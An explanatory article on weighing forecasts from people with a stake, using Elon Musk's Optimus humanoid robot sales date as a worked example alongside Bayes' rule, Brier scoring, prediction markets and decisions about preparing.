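1. Write down the event, its stage and its deadline.
2. Ask who gains if people believe the date, and who gains if they don't.
3. Find what the speaker tells regulators, courts or investors when a false statement could bring a penalty.
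4. Look up how late similar forecasts were, starting with the speaker's own.
5. Find a forecast from somebody with no stake.
6. Record the claim with a probability, and score it when the deadline passes.

Elon Musk's forecast about Optimus, a humanoid (roughly person-shaped) robot that Tesla is developing, is a suitable claim to test. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, 2026, Musk said Tesla would probably be selling Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Tesla to sell Optimus robots to public next year, Elon Musk says* (2026).

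### Checking the Optimus claim

"Selling to the public" could mean taking deposits on a website or delivering robots to people's homes. Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?* shows a betting market on whether Optimus will be on sale to the general public before 2027. The market's rule also accepts "another humanoid robot", and Octagon's *Tesla Optimus released this year?*, an analysis of the same market, says pre-orders count. A website taking deposits could therefore settle the bet before anyone owned a robot. A fairer test of Musk's claim is whether, by December 31, 2027, Tesla has delivered an Optimus to a member of the public who bought it.

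In the transcript in Gigafact's *By the end of next year I think would be selling humanoid…* (2026), Musk says Tesla will start selling its humanoid robot when it is confident that the robot is very reliable, very safe and able to do a wide range of tasks. Engadget's *Elon Musk just told Davos that Tesla will sell humanoid robots* points out that this condition gives him an excuse if the date slips. A reader can note the condition and still judge the forecast by its date, because customers and investors would plan around it.

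Sceptics also make mistakes by treating separate events as one. Investors kept funding humanoid robots, and State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* explains that its forecasters had not separated the question of continued funding from whether the robots would work commercially.

Tesla gains if people believe Musk's date. Its car business has been struggling, and he has said the company's fortunes will depend increasingly on humanoid robots. Yi (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* ("Optimus goes into production, but Musk cools expectations"), reports that Tesla's third-quarter profit fell 43% from a year earlier. Musk's pay award depends partly on Tesla's market value, which an early date can raise. The award also depends partly on product goals, which a forecast alone can't meet.

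Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025), an annual report required by American law, describes Optimus as "in development" and warns that its launch may be delayed. It also says that Tesla's past guidance has been wrong about when production of new products would increase. The warning about Optimus is weak evidence that the robot is behind schedule, because the report has similar warnings about vehicles, batteries and solar roofs, and Tesla's lawyers would probably have included it anyway.

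Statements about the present are more useful than forecasts. In July 2026 Tesla listed both production lines for its Optimus robot as under construction. By October it had started early production in Fremont, California, but according to Yi it disclosed no output, order or revenue figures for the robot.

Musk was also more cautious with investors than he had been in Davos. Six days after the speech, executives said on an earnings call that production would grow slowly and would not make a material difference immediately, according to MarketBeat (2026). In another call, transcribed by AllMind, Musk said Optimus would be Tesla's hardest product ever to scale because it had no supply chain.

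In October, Musk told investors that Tesla would deliver its Optimus robot to outside companies around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that he listed the hands, the AI and durability as unsolved, including keeping a robot from wearing out after a month. The admission damaged him a little less than it seems, because Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, had already relayed a report of the trouble with the hands. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk still expected production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

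If companies get their first robots at the end of 2027, the public probably won't have any by then. Homes are also harder places for robots to work than factories. Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, explains that industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on somebody.

Tesla's earlier dates for Optimus have slipped repeatedly. According to Morris (2024), Musk said in April 2024 that deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025, and three months later he hoped for high production for those companies in 2026. Counting to the end of each target year, deliveries were 20 months away in April 2024 and still 14 months away in October 2026, so the wait had shrunk by only six months in 30.

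Based on other forecasts, a reader can roughly correct for the interest behind one by assuming that a project will take twice as long as its maker promises. Musk's Davos date was 23 months away when he gave it, so doubling the wait gives late 2029.

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores volunteers' forecasts, provides a neutral estimate. In December 2024, its *When will "Tesla Bots" be available to US consumers?* (2021) showed a median of March 2029 and a one-in-four chance of availability by June 2027. Interpolating between those dates gives a probability of a little over 30% by the end of 2027. The volunteers made these forecasts before the Davos speech but after hearing Musk's earlier promises, and Tesla shareholders can take part.

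Volunteers' forecasts can also be unstable. On the Metaculus question *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots*, forecasters in June 2025 gave Tesla a 10% chance of making 1,000 identical robots before 2028. By late October their forecast was 33%, up 15 points in a week.

### How much should each statement count?

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. When the evidence is a statement, the rule compares how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true with how likely they would be to make it if it were false.

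Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a technology will arrive within five years. An advocate who wants it to seem close would say "soon" with probability 0.9 if that is true and 0.8 if it is false. Among 100 such technologies, 30 will arrive in time, and the advocate says "soon" about 27 of them. The advocate also says "soon" about 56 of the other 70. Only 27 of these 83 statements are right, so hearing one raises the reader's estimate to

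(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33%

The same calculation works for other speakers:

| Statement | Probability of hearing it if the technology will arrive in time | Probability of hearing it if it won't | Reader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate says "soon" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Neutral source says "soon" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Supporter admits a delay | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18% |

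The neutral source is more persuasive because it seldom says "soon" when that is false. The advocate more often says "soon" about things that do arrive, but that matters less.

The same advocate can also admit to delay, since somebody who says "soon" 90% or 80% of the time says something else the other 10% or 20%. Their optimism should raise the reader's estimate by less than three percentage points, while an admission of delay should lower it by twelve. An advocate's unwelcome statements therefore deserve most of the reader's attention. Several founders of humanoid robot companies made such statements at an industry event in 2025. Brooks cites a Wall Street Journal report in which one of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

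For Optimus, the reader can start from the Metaculus figure of roughly 30% and ignore the Davos speech, which barely changes it. Musk's October statement that companies would get their first robots around the end of 2027 matters more. The probability that he would say this might be 0.1 if Tesla were on course to sell to the public by that date, and 0.6 if it weren't, which lowers the estimate to about 7%. These inputs are guesses, and raising the first to 0.3 would give 18%. We would put the chance at about 10%.

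### Two advocates, one source

Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. If two neutral sources work independently, each with the probabilities in the table, and both say "soon", the estimate rises from 30% to 60% after the first and to 84% after the second. But if the second only repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 60%, because the second would repeat "soon" whether or not it was true.

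Forecasts from advocates on opposite sides are not always independent. If a union warns that robots will replace its members by 2028 and takes that date from a robot maker, a legislator who hears both has heard the same forecast twice. News reports of Musk's Davos speech are evidence that he gave the date, but they add no evidence that Tesla will meet it. A reader can check whether forecasts are independent by tracing each date to the person who first worked it out.

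A second speaker who checks the claim before repeating it adds evidence. Suppose a journalist repeats every true forecast and half of the false ones. The journalist's report would raise a reader's estimate that the forecast is true from 60% to 75%.

### Scores, bets and forecasting platforms

A recorded probability can be scored when the deadline passes. The usual method, called the Brier score, is

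score = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Our 10% for Optimus will score 0.01 if no member of the public has one by the deadline, and 0.81 if somebody does.

This rule penalises exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 10% and says so expects a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If they say 90% to attract attention, their expected score is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, which is about eight times worse.

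A good score on easy questions proves little. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting that the sun will rise, and concludes that forecasters can be judged only against one another. Vague predictions are also hard to score. Brooks predicts that humanoids' dexterity in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but nobody has defined how dexterous a robot must be for that prediction to be wrong.

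Some of the best evidence on improving forecast accuracy comes from a tournament that the American intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2011. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions and found that working in teams and a short training in probability each made forecasts more accurate. But the researchers scored everybody, so the experiment doesn't show how much scoring alone helps.

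In a later part of the same research, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared betting markets with polls of forecasters. The markets beat a simple average of the polls, but the polls did better once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Most of the questions concerned world events within the next year or so, so the results are weaker evidence about technology several years ahead. Superforecasters with excellent short-range records still predicted that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics ten years later than it did.

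Betting gives people a reason to be honest, but a small market is easy to distort. Octagon counted 4,567 contracts traded on the Optimus market in June 2026, when the price implied a chance of 12% to 16%. If each contract paid $1, all of that trading cost roughly $700, so a determined supporter could have moved the price for less than the cost of an advertisement. The rules shown by Solflare bar Tesla and anyone with inside information from trading, which makes manipulation harder but also excludes the people who know most about the robot.

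A reader who can't find a neutral forecast may soon be able to get a good one from an AI model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on ForecastBench, a test that ranks people and AI models together, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in about a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI in May 2026 was approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's combined volunteer forecast but was still well behind professional forecasters. A forecast from a model whose maker has a stake in the answer needs the same checks as one from a person with a stake in it.

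### When discounting goes too far

A reader who dismisses everyone with a stake in a forecast will eventually dismiss one that is right. Musk's record is a good reason to doubt his date for Optimus, but not to doubt that some company will sell a useful robot. Forecasters gave a 74% chance to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, which asks about a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. Tesla could miss its own deadline by years and a rival could still sell such a robot before 2030.

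A forecast can justify preparation even if its date is unlikely to be met. Suppose a safety agency could spend $2 million now to write a standard for walking robots in homes, and that the standard would prevent injuries and recalls costing $50 million if the robots go on sale.

| Decision | Cost if robots are on sale by the end of 2027 | Cost if they aren't | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
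| Write the standard now | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Wait | $50 million | $0 | $5 million |

The agency should write the standard, even though there is a 90% chance it won't be needed by then. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of needing the standard is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent, which here is $2 million divided by $50 million, or 4%. An agency that responded to ten separate alarms like this one would spend $20 million and expect to prevent one $50 million loss. The other nine would probably look like false alarms. If the agency's funders lost patience after the first few, it might have no money left for the alarm that mattered, so it should publish its 10% estimate when it asks for the money.

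The same 10% chance doesn't justify every kind of preparation. Suppose a care home stops training new staff because it expects robots to do the work by a certain date. It saves $100,000 if the robots arrive by then, but loses $500,000 if they don't, because it has to hire agency workers. Stopping the training makes financial sense only if the care home is more than 83% sure the robots will arrive on time.
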